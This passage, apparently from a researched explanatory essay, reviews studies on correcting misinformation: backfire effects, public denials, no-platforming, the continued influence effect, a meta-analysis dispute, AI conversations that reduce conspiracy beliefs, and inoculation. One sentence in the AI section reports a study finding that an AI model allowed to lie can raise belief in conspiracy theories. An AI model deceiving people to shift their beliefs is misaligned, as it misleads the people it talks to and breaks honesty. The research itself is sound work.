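In the hostile settings, the same information widened the gap between the parties by about 5 points on average. But people still moved 3 points towards unwelcome evidence, so there was no general backfire. For example, if an article in favour of the law raises support by 7 points among Democrats and 3 among Republicans, both groups become more supportive, but the gap between them grows by 4 points.

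A polite article in favour of the law raised support by 6 points among Republicans who had first written criticism of their own party, but had no effect on those who had written about disliking Democrats. A reader might reasonably trust an insulting article less because its writer seems biased, but that can't explain this difference, because the writing task gave people no new information about health care or the article. Kim assigned the writing tasks at random, so the two groups should have had similar knowledge and values. That makes this better evidence of partisan bias than the death penalty experiment was.

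Kim also simulated how unbiased people following Bayes' rule would respond to unwelcome evidence. Participants' responses closely matched the simulation in the calm setting but not in the hostile ones. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Taber and Lodge chose arguments to arouse strong feelings. In a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, people who received opposing views on Twitter became more partisan, but they may also have met a lot of abuse there. Wood and Porter's participants saw corrections without abuse.

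Kim's calm setting may have made people unusually open to the other side, because they had just criticised their own party. But the first experiment had no such task, and people still responded to unwelcome evidence. Both experiments used volunteers from an online marketplace and concerned a single law, and results might differ on a subject such as immigration or election fraud. The second experiment had no follow-up survey, so the extra disagreement may have lasted for months or disappeared as soon as people calmed down.

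## Whether denying a claim in public spreads it

Suppose a dozen people in a pub have heard a rumour that a builder bribed an engineer to pass a bridge. If the engineer denies it in a letter to the newspaper, thousands of subscribers will hear the accusation for the first time. The letter could strengthen the rumour even if it angers nobody. The accusation will sound familiar when readers next come across it, the denial suggests that somebody believes it, and a reply from an official can make it seem worth serious debate.

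### Familiar myths

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have heard or read it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. People may also assume that a familiar claim is widely accepted. That would be reasonable if they had heard it from many independent sources, but not if one source had repeated it.

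A correction usually repeats the claim it corrects. People also tend to forget the details of a message before it stops feeling familiar, so a reader might later recognise a story about a bribe without remembering that she read it in a denial. If a correction increases belief in a claim by making it more familiar, researchers call this a familiarity backfire effect.

Much of the worry about this effect goes back to one unpublished study. In 2007 Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz gave people a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. According to *Going with the Grain of Cognition* (2016), readers could tell the myths from the facts immediately afterwards, but most had trouble half an hour later. Ecker and colleagues note that the readers also thought worse of the vaccine than people who hadn't seen the flyer. Psychologists then advised teachers, journalists and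 health workers to avoid repeating myths.

The fact that readers mix up myths and facts doesn't show that the flyer backfired. Suppose 40% of people believe a myth before they read a flyer, 5% just afterwards, and 20% half an hour later. The flyer has lost much of its effect, but it has still halved belief in the myth. The drop in people's opinion of the vaccine is better evidence of harm, because it comes from a comparison with people who saw no flyer.

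Later studies mostly suggest the opposite. Ecker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cameron's group tested the same flyer alongside other formats. After a week, every format had reduced misconceptions, with the list of myths and facts reducing them most and a version with only the facts reducing them least. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) describes a repeat of a 2017 experiment in which a list of myths and facts had seemed to strengthen false beliefs about vaccines. In the repeat, the list weakened those beliefs, with no backfire immediately or seven days later.

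*Different vaccination debunking interventions*, by Morgan, Kornides and colleagues, tested three formats for correcting myths on 890 American adults worried about vaccine safety. Some read a myth followed by the facts, some a fact, then the myth, then another fact, and some only facts. One myth was that the COVID-19 vaccine causes infertility. Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) reports that none of the formats made people less willing to get vaccinated than a control group, and that the myth followed by the facts made them more willing. Many of these people had probably met the myths before, though, so the trial doesn't settle what happens when a correction introduces people to a myth they hadn't heard.

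A correction could also work while repetition worked against it. Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (2026), in *Familiarity backfire effects?*, measured the two effects separately, using false stories about companies, such as one that Procter & Gamble had given its profits to the Church of Satan. In their first study, 466 people rated the accuracy of such stories from 1 to 4:

| What people had seen | Average rating |
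|---|---|
| The story once, with no label | 2.24 |
| The story twice, with no label | 2.40 |
| The story twice, labelled "disputed" the second time | 2.22 |
| The story twice, labelled "false" the second time | 1.81 |

Repetition raised belief by about 0.15 points. The "false" label lowered it by almost four times as much, while the "disputed" label did little more than offset the increase from repetition. "Disputed" is a weaker word, and it also suggests that some people think the story is true.

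People in this study could see the label while they rated the story, so they didn't have to remember it. In a later study, with 1,400 people, the label appeared only the first time they saw a story. When the story came up again without a label, people who had seen it labeled "false" still believed it less than people seeing it for the first time.

### Claims the audience has never heard

The engineer's main worry is the subscribers who know nothing about the bribe. A first encounter should add more familiarity than a tenth, so a correction seems most likely to backfire on people like them. The experiment in which Ecker and colleagues put red crosses beside obscure false claims was the second of three, with 1,718 people in all. The averages below come from tests a week after the corrections, and show agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements that would make sense if the false claims were true:

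| Experiment | Read nothing | Read only the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, with an easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, with a hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small but statistically significant backfire. But when the researchers asked those participants directly whether they believed the false claims, the two groups gave almost identical answers. The second experiment used the same method with more people and found no backfire. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while they read each correction. A hard pattern should have made them less able to remember the word "FALSE", but even then the corrections did not backfire. When the pattern was easy, the corrections reduced belief. Ecker and colleagues calculated that the main results of the three experiments together were about nine times as probable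 if the corrections had no effect as if they had one.

The comparison could have hidden a small backfire. The researchers separately recruited the people who read nothing, and those people had to take part only once. Between 16% and 32% of the people who read corrections, depending on the experiment, didn't come back a week later. Those who did may have been more conscientious or had better memories than the people who read nothing.

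The corrections in the second experiment didn't spread the false claims, but their benefit wore off within a week.

### What a denial suggests

In *Correcting the unknown* (Autry and Duarte, 2021), people read passages that, for example, did or didn't describe a witness seeing a blue car. Some passages then said that the car was not blue. This denial made readers mention the blue car less when they answered questions later if they had already read about it, but more if they hadn't. A denial in the middle of a story can be more puzzling than a fact-check, which makes it obvious that somebody has made the claim.

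Mentioning a blue car doesn't show that someone believes there was one. People who have read nothing about a blue car hardly ever mention one, so almost any text containing the words will increase the number of mentions. Autry and Duarte's result was also clearest with a single passage, and it was not statistically significant when they used six.

Readers may have wondered why anyone would say that a car was not blue. People normally expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, a principle central to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. *Unlicensed Corrections Violate the Gricean Maxims of Communication* (Thomas and Autry, 2024) tested this idea with text messages about the meanings of made-up words. When a message denied that a word had a certain meaning, and nothing in the context explained the denial, people used that false meaning more than if they had received no information.

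In 2023, researchers at the University of Western Australia published three experiments with 1,156 people that tested for the same effect in more realistic stories. In one story, a football club left out its star player, and the chairman denied that the reason was a failed drug test. Readers who hadn't heard about a drug test before the denial were no more likely to blame drugs than readers of a story that didn't mention one. In the second experiment, which used rating scales, such denials lowered belief in the denied claim immediately but made no difference after a week.

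The third experiment included denials that people had reason to doubt. A city spokesperson said the cost of a new stadium had not caused a budget deficit, and a player's agent said his client had not failed a drug test. These denials made people blame the stadium or the drugs more often when they answered in their own words. One participant reasoned that if the city said the deficit was not due to the sports arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena." But the same denials had no significant effect on the rating scales. The trusted and distrusted denials also came from different stories, so something other than trust may explain why their effects differed.

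That participant's reasoning can be sound. Suppose a subscriber thinks there is a 1% chance that the builder bribed the engineer. She thinks a rumour of bribery would go round 50% of the time if there had been a bribe and 5% of the time if there hadn't. Once a rumour exists, the council would deny it whether or not it was true. An independent auditor would clear a guilty engineer only 5% of the time and an innocent one 95% of the time. Her credence in the bribe should then change as follows:

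| | Before | After the council's denial | After the auditor clears the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had not heard the rumour | 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| She had already heard it | 9% | 9% | 0.5% |

The council's denial is worthless as evidence about the bribe, but the reader learns from it that there is a rumour, which multiplies her odds that the bribe happened by ten. She also learns of the rumour from the auditor's report, but the report's findings then divide her odds by 19. A denial can therefore backfire on a perfectly rational reader if she hadn't heard the accusation and doesn't trust the person denying it.

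In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested how newspaper headlines affected students' impressions of unfamiliar political candidates. Some headlines made an accusation, such as a link to the Mafia, some asked whether it was true, some denied it, and some were neutral. Questions did almost as much damage as accusations. Denials did much less, but they still left a somewhat worse impression than neutral headlines. In another of the experiments, people discounted accusations from a disreputable newspaper, but its questions were still harmful.

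These students may have reasoned like the subscriber, since newspapers rarely print that someone is *not* linked to the Mafia unless somebody has said that he is. But such reasoning can't explain an experiment that Wegner and two colleagues published in 1985. They gave people false feedback on their performance on a task, after warning some of them that the feedback would be false. Those who were warned could infer nothing from the feedback, but it still influenced their opinions of their ability. So a denied statement can influence people both because they draw conclusions from the denial and because they fail to set the statement aside.

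### Giving a claim a platform

A public reply can also make a claim look respectable. In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Levy (2019) makes a related point about invitations to speak. Levy thinks the usual defence of such invitations, that bad arguments should be answered with better ones, overlooks higher-order evidence. This is evidence about how good other evidence is, or how well people judge it. Suppose you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill, and you get £34 while she gets £36. If she is as good at arithmetic as you are, her answer should make you less sure of yours, even though you have learned nothing new about the prices.

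An invitation from a university is higher-order evidence because the university chose the speaker over many others, which suggests that she is competent and sincere. The more selective and prestigious the host, the stronger the evidence. Someone who stands on a soapbox in a park has selected himself, so he gains no credibility from being there. Levy makes a similar comparison with a discredited documentary claiming that root-canal treatment causes cancer. It gained a little more credibility from being on Netflix than it would have from being on YouTube, where anyone can post a video.

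Levy argues that rebutting a speaker doesn't remove the evidence that her invitation provides. If a university invites someone who denies climate change, another speaker can refute her claims about the climate, but that doesn't show that the university was wrong to consider her an expert. To show that, a critic would have to reveal something about the invitation, for example that she had made a large donation or was the dean's cousin. So organisers who know that a view is false have a reason not to invite someone to defend it, because the invitation would produce misleading evidence that is hard to rebut.

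A rebuttal can still outweigh evidence that it can't remove. If a student thinks the speaker's view is 10% likely to be true, and the invitation doubles her odds, she moves to 18%. If a reply from the audience then divides her odds by ten, she ends at about 2%. A poor talk may also make her think less of the people who chose the speaker. Levy's argument is stronger for people who see the poster but never attend, because they go up to 18% and stay there.

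One reader of Levy's article objected that speakers barred by universities often dispute the evidence that their opponents call settled. Levy replied that people don't have to reopen a question whenever someone disputes it, and gave the example of evolution. The reader answered that a barred speaker can then present the ban as proof that the authorities are suppressing the truth. Levy accepted this risk, and agreed that a ban can serve as higher-order evidence for the speaker's view. But he added that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just to be able to say they had debated them. He thought that whether a debate or a ban gives a view more legitimacy was partly a question for experiments, and that the answer might differ from issue to issue.

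Philosophers have since given more weight to the drawbacks of refusing speakers a platform. Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, give reasons against no-platforming that concern knowledge rather than rights, and note that Levy took a more modest position in a later paper. *Not up for debate* (2026) argues that asking whether a question is settled isn't enough, since there can be reasons concerning knowledge to refuse a platform on an open question and to grant one on a settled question.

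### Answering a denier or staying away

Scientists invited to debate someone who rejects the scientific evidence often have to decide whether their presence would help the other side. In 2019, two researchers at the University of Erfurt published six online experiments on this question, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Everyone heard or read an interview with such a person, usually about a vaccine and once about climate change. A scientist then replied in one of three ways or didn't appear.

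In the vaccine debates, for example, the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100% safe. Some scientists answered with facts about the vaccine's safety record. Others pointed out the trick of demanding a standard that no medical product, not even aspirin, could meet. The rest did both.

The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Replying with facts reduced the damage to people's intentions to get vaccinated or act on climate change (a standardised effect of about 0.33), and so did pointing out the denier's rhetorical trick (about 0.31). Doing both was not reliably better than doing one. The replies didn't backfire among people who distrusted vaccines or among American conservatives, and in several comparisons they helped these groups most.

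This is good evidence that a scientist should answer if the debate will go ahead anyway. If her appearance gave the denier extra standing, her arguments more than made up for it. But every participant heard the denier, so the experiments don't show what would have happened if nobody had interviewed him. In five of the six experiments, people's attitudes and intentions generally ended up worse than before the debate, even when a scientist replied. The researchers therefore concluded that a scientist should refuse to take part if that would get the debate cancelled. They measured attitudes immediately after each debate, so nobody knows how long the benefit of the replies would have lasted.

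### When coverage amplifies a claim

When a false claim is circulating in a small online group, journalists have to decide whether to report on it. The media scholar Whitney Phillips interviewed dozens of journalists for *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a report about covering extremists and online manipulators. She advises reporters to ask whether a story has passed a "tipping point", meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it began. If it hasn't, even a hostile article can give it a much larger audience, which is often what the people behind it want. Ignoring a story that has already spread may leave the false version unchallenged. Phillips also asks reporters to consider whether an article would do any public good and whether it would expose the targets of abuse to further abuse.

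This is compatible with the finding that corrections don't spread misinformation to new audiences. That finding is based on average ratings, which a correction could leave unchanged while still increasing the number of people who talk about a claim. The people in Ecker's experiments who had read nothing still gave answers near the middle of the scale, because the researchers had asked them about something they had never considered. Outside an experiment, nobody would have asked them, and they wouldn't have repeated the claim to a friend or acted on it.

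How much this matters depends on how many people already know the claim. Suppose a newspaper with 100,000 readers denies a rumour. Among those who have heard it, the denial cuts the share who believe it from 40% to 20%. Among those who haven't, it creates believers out of 1%, perhaps because they distrust the newspaper:

| Readers who had already heard the rumour | Believers lost | Believers gained | Overall change |
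|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 990 | 790 more |
| 5% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 fewer |
| 60% | 12,000 | 400 | 11,600 fewer |

On these figures, the denial does more good than harm once about one reader in twenty has heard the rumour. If the denial created no new believers, the newspaper could print it at any stage without that harm, although it might waste readers' time or do harm in other ways. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to fight false health claims, cites findings that warnings and fact-checks can make people more suspicious of true information too. For people who had never heard the false claim, this harm may outweigh the benefit. Ecker and colleagues also warn that a correction can spread a way of thinking about a subject. An official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming, but leave them thinking of climate policy as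 a matter of taxes.

The content of the denial matters too. People are more likely to remember a correction that explains why the claim is false. A bare denial also leaves people without an explanation when it rules out the only cause a story has mentioned. If the football club says only that its player didn't fail a drug test, fans still don't know why he isn't playing. Saying that he has injured his knee would explain his absence, and the club may not need to mention drugs at all.

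The engineer could similarly publish the inspection report, along with an independent firm's check of her measurements, instead of announcing that she took no bribe. Subscribers who had heard the rumour would have a reason to doubt it, and the others would learn that the bridge was sound without hearing about a bribe. If most of the town had already heard the rumour, she would do better to answer it directly, since people might not otherwise connect the report with it.

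## How much belief a good refutation removes

Suppose the engineer answers the bribery rumour with an auditor's report, and every reader accepts that nobody paid a bribe. A year later the same builder bids to build a school. Some councillors feel uneasy about him and, when asked why, mention the bridge. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People go on using false information after a correction, though usually less than before. The councillors think better of the builder than they did when they believed the rumour, so the correction hasn't backfired, but it hasn't fully restored his reputation.

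### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known demonstration of the effect. Participants read short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some readers later learned that the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?" Those who read the correction generally remembered it, but they still blamed the paint and gas about as often as readers who had seen no correction. The correction worked much better when another message gave evidence of arson.

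Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran four online experiments with the same story. In two (78 and 157 people), participants wrote their own answers. In the other two (75 and 166 people), they divided points among four possible causes. The correction alone significantly reduced reliance on the paint and gas in only one experiment of each kind. They suspect that its effect on written answers is real but too small for experiments of the usual size to detect reliably.

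As with the denied blue car, people can mention the paint and gas without believing they were there. In the two larger experiments, some participants never read the original report and learned about the paint and gas only from a message saying that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty. They mentioned the paint and gas about as often as people who had read the false report and then the correction, even though they had never believed the false report. A reader asked what could have caused an explosion may, with no better idea, name the only explosive thing in the story. So experiments of this kind probably overstate how much false belief survives a correction.

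### A gap in the story or a lapse of memory

One explanation of the effect is that people build a mental model of an event, in which each part explains another. Gas cylinders explain the explosions, and carelessness explains why the cylinders were there. Removing the cylinders from the model leaves the explosions unexplained, and people may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct one with a gap. This would explain why the evidence of arson helped so much.

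The other explanation is that people keep both the false report and the correction in memory. A question about the fire brings the report to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. This fits the finding that people who read only the correction mentioned the paint and gas just as often. It fits less well with the readers who could recall the correction when asked, although people can remember a fact when prompted and still not think of it when it matters.

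The two explanations can both be right, and most experiments fit either. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tried to separate them by giving 435 people a story about a town that shuts down its waterworks after dead fish appear in the water. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later said that no evidence incriminated the company. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Half the participants learned who the source was just before each statement, and half learned it afterwards but well before the final questions.

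Hey and colleagues found that a source's credibility mattered only when people learned about it early. Those people relied more on an accusation from a journalist than on one from a blogger, and a journalist's retraction reduced that reliance more than a blogger's did. If an accusation's continued influence after a retraction came entirely from what people recall when they answer, learning about the sources late should also have helped, because people could then have discounted what the blogger said. Late information should do little if the influence comes from how people build the story as they read.

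This is good evidence that much of the effect arises during reading. Hey and colleagues also asked people to interpret the story after each statement, and found that these interpretations accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's. That evidence is weaker because the interpretation questions resembled the final ones, so people may have given similar answers to both just to be consistent. Answering them also made people think harder about the story than a newspaper reader would.

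The gap explanation predicts less continued influence when the false information explains nothing. Research on people's impressions of others partly supports this. *Did he or didn't he?* describes that evidence as mixed, and suggests that a retracted accusation may keep affecting impressions only when it fits with everything else people know about the person. In a list of unrelated facts about someone, the accusation doesn't explain the other facts.

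### Some leftover belief is reasonable

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company pollutes a river. A newspaper reports that it does, and her estimate rises to 60%. The newspaper then prints a correction, and her estimate falls to 35%. The correction removed 25 of the 40 points the report added, and 15 remain.

She may be right to keep those 15 points. The report multiplied her odds by six, from 1:4 to 3:2. To return to 20%, she would have to think the correction six times as probable if the company is innocent as if it is guilty. If she thinks it only about 2.8 times as probable, perhaps because the company threatened to sue, she should stop at 35%. As with the handrails, a correction showing that the reporter had no evidence should take her back to 20%, and only new evidence of innocence, such as clean water samples, should take her lower.

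Experiments rarely measure how much people trust a correction, so researchers usually can't tell how much of the belief that remains afterward is a mistake. They can measure how much belief remains, though they have disagreed even about how to do that.

### The dispute over science corrections

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis, statistically combined earlier experiments with a total of 6,878 people. Corrections greatly reduced belief in the false information (effect size d = 1.14 to 1.33), but substantial belief remained afterwards (d = 0.75 to 1.06).

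In 2023 two of the same researchers, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, published a meta-analysis of misinformation about science, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. The abstract sounded much more pessimistic, reporting that attempts to debunk such misinformation "were, on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding errors, the average d was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, so the effect might have been zero.

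The psychologist Joe Simmons showed in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025) that this figure is an average of two different measures. The meta-analysis measured how far corrections lowered belief and how much false belief persisted after them, scored persistence as a negative number, and averaged the two. Simmons compared this to taking a man who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, averaging the five he lost with the five he didn't, and concluding that the diet did nothing. When Simmons separated the two measures, corrections lowered belief by a d of 0.48 and the persistence score was −0.39, both statistically significant.

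The reader of the newspaper shows what the average measures. Her belief went from 20% to 60%, and the last column gives the score for each place it might have ended after the correction:

| Belief after the correction | Points removed | Points remaining | Average, counting remaining points as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 35% | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 45% | 15 | 25 | −5 |
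| 60% | 0 | 40 | −20 |

A score of zero means the correction removed half of the belief the false report had added. A correction that did nothing would score −20.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They thought it mattered because people treat meta-analyses as the best available evidence. By their count, about 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it to say that corrections of science misinformation have little or no effect.

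Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that by "debunking" they had meant eliminating a misconception, not just weakening it. On that definition, zero is a sensible dividing line between corrections that mostly succeed and those that mostly fail. Their preregistered aim had been to find out what makes corrections more or less effective, and only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so combining the two let the analysis use far more data. They also saw signs that researchers leave failed corrections and persistence studies that find little persistence unpublished, while the combined results looked more balanced. They had also reported the effect of corrections separately (0.39 in the corrected version, using a different statistical model from Simmons's) and "never suggested that corrections had no effect".

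The reply shows that they had reasons for combining the figures and that a careful reader could find the separate results, but it doesn't make the combined figure easy to interpret. They write that a negative score would signal backfire, yet the fourth row of the table has a negative score even though the correction lowered belief by 15 points. Two sets of results with opposite biases can also look balanced when combined, even if neither is accurate.

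The two sides also disagreed about how often people had been misled. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 papers, while Chan and Albarracín counted six of the same 52. Chan and Albarracín's reply lists a 2025 article, co-written by Albarracín, which says that defensive thinking seemed "to make the effect of corrections negligible". They classify that article as comparing people with and without earlier beliefs. Even so, if the measure's own author can describe it this way, it will probably confuse other people too.

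Corrections of science misinformation lower belief, but apparently by less than the 2017 estimate. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of uncorrected people believe the claim more than the average corrected person does. With a d of 1.14, the figure would be about 87%. Part of the difference may arise because people often have opinions about vaccines before an experiment begins, but none about an invented warehouse. These averages are better evidence that corrections lower belief than of how much they lower it. Simmons advises against quoting any of them, including his own, because the underlying studies differ so much.

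### What makes a correction work better

Detail seems to help most. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who co-wrote the 2017 meta-analysis, told the Association for Psychological Science that simply calling something false, or briefly explaining why, is "largely ineffective". That is a little too strong, since the bare label "false" clearly lowered belief in the stories about Procter & Gamble and other companies. But the American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also concludes that corrections work best when they give a detailed reason why the claim is wrong.

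A correction seems to reduce belief more when it includes a good replacement explanation than when it only adds detail. In the first of Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments where people divided points among causes, the correction alone did not significantly reduce reliance on the paint and gas, but the correction with evidence of arson did. The difference between the two corrected groups was less clear, and they barely differed in the matching experiment with written answers. These groups had only 20 to 25 people each. A replacement explanation also has to be true, and the engineer may not know who started the rumour or why.

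Chan, Jones and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted more after a correction when people had come up with reasons to support them. For example, someone who has spent an evening explaining to friends why a builder must have paid a bribe is likely to hold on to that belief more than someone who only read the headline.

*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. The waterworks experiment suggests that readers should learn who is correcting the claim before they read the correction, since a trustworthy name at the end may come too late.

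Style seems to matter much less. The APA statement cites findings that rude, neutral and friendly corrections worked about equally well, as did corrections that seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments comparing formats that different theories had recommended, and the choice made little difference. A writer who has the reasons and the evidence need not worry about whether to state the myth or the fact first.

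### How quickly the effect fades

The effect of a correction can fade quickly. In Ecker's second experiment, red crosses lowered belief in obscure claims almost immediately, but about 98% of the drop had disappeared after a week.

Those corrections were very easy to forget because they gave no reasons and dealt with subjects that few participants had thought about. A person who learns why a claim is false can work out the answer again after forgetting the correction. If that is what makes a correction last, detailed replies to beliefs people care about should have longer-lasting effects.

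### Conversations with an AI model

Some of the longest-lasting effects come from experiments in which an AI model responds to a believer's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. In a three-round conversation, the model then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed the participant's reasons. A control group talked to it about something else.

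The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A fall of 20% would take someone from 80 to 64, so a typical believer still believed, but less confidently. The drop was surprising because many psychologists thought people hold such theories to meet emotional or social needs, in which case evidence should hardly affect them.

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had told the journal they had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, they said the findings survived a reanalysis. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 reduce the number of believers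 in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The fall in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

Similar conversations have also weakened beliefs closely tied to identity. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Their confidence fell more when an AI model answered their particular claims than when they were simply told the claims were wrong. Appealing to their values made no significant difference. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that conversations reduced belief in those theories and improved attitudes toward Jews among people who had started out hostile.

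### Whether the facts do the work

An AI model is also patient and polite, and it writes a great deal. Any of these qualities might be what persuades people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed them one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 believers had different versions of the conversation:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
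|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did significantly worse than the standard one. With about 130 people in most groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. It shows that none of the other features was responsible for most of the effect, but they may still have contributed something. The difference between 10.9 and 13.8 could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that shorter replies are better.

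Without the evidence, the AI used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead. So the experiment compares evidence with these substitutes, which did badly.

The researchers also checked whether people had conceded only a detail. Someone who believes in a plot because of a suspicious photograph might accept that the photograph is innocent and still believe in the plot. The statement participants rated often mentioned such evidence, so their ratings could fall without any change in the underlying belief. When the AI left the evidence out of the statement, belief still fell by 13.3 points, no less than usual.

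The second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single message answering the participant's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. Adjusted for starting beliefs, the single message's effect was an estimated 79% of the conversation's, with a plausible range of 58% to about 100%. Among people who began above 50, 23% fell below it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

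The usual effect size makes these results look larger than they are. The standard conversation lowered belief by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did, for a d of 0.88, more than twice the 0.39 for science corrections. But d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and the first ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 because people could take part only if they rated their theory at 50 or above. After the standard conversation in the first experiment, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 25, which would give a d of about 0.5.

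A fact sheet lowers belief much less than a reply to the reader's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a language model lowered belief in participants' theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, while a list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1. The facts have to address what the particular believer thinks, which a general list often doesn't do.

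The conversations about Trump are hard to explain if only facts change minds, because the public knew almost nothing about the gunman at the time. The AI relied more on pointing out how little anyone knew and asking what would count as evidence. Both give people reason to be less confident in a theory, though neither shows that it is false. Someone who is 80% sure of a theory and notices that he has little evidence for it should become less sure, just as the reader should have when she learned that handrails explained the hum.

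Participants also had no time to check most of what the AI told them, so these experiments show the effect of relevant and plausible evidence, whether or not it is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI model allowed to lie can also raise belief in conspiracy theories, although later corrections reversed the increase.

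### Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

People might give in to an AI because they think it is neutral or all-knowing. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and Alonso tested this with 955 participants, describing the same kind of AI model to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Belief fell in every group, with no significant differences between groups.

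Belief fell somewhat more among people who trusted AI more. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments with 2,594 people, who rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. For each extra point of trust, belief fell about 2 points more. Even among people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average), belief fell about 11 points more than in the control group. The experiments didn't assign people a level of trust, so those who trust AI more may differ in other ways, such as how readily they change their minds in general.

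None of this shows that a person could do as well, because the "human expert" was still an AI. It could give a detailed answer to whatever theory a participant named, and few people know enough about the moon landings, the Kennedy assassination and vaccine trials to do that.

### Whether the change lasts and spreads

The two-month result from 2024 remains the main evidence that these conversations have a lasting effect on the belief they address. *Just the Facts* measured belief only immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the effect of a single message lasts as long as that of a conversation.

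The experiments on Trump and Kirk tested whether the change carried over to new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had had the debunking conversation were less likely than the others to think the truth about this incident would stay hidden. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the same kind of conversation had made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church. It did lower belief in general claims, such as that hidden groups control world events, by about 3 points out of 100, though this result was barely statistically significant. One conversation may make people slightly more sceptical of the next theory, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it lowers belief in the theory discussed.

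The engineer doesn't need an AI model's breadth of knowledge, because she only needs to know about one bridge. If she holds an open evening and asks each resident what worries them, she can show the handrail measurements to the man who heard the hum and the auditor's report to the woman who heard about the bribe. A leaflet with all her findings would reach more people, but most of it would cover questions they hadn't asked.

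## How hearing refuted objections protects a belief

The engineer can answer the campaigner's next letter before it appears. Suppose she expects him to write about the humming deck. She warns residents that somebody may soon try to convince them the bridge is unsafe. She mentions the hum in one sentence, without his recordings and wind tables, and explains that it comes from the handrails. When the newspaper prints his full case a few days later, residents who heard her explanation will probably change their minds less than those who didn't.

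Psychologists call this inoculation, because it resembles giving someone a weakened virus so that the body can resist the real one. William McGuire developed the idea around 1960. The engineer's warning is the first step, which McGuire called a threat because it shows people that somebody could attack their belief. Next come a weakened objection, its refutation, and finally the real attack. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, explain that the warning can be implicit, since an unexpected objection is enough to show people that their belief is open to attack.

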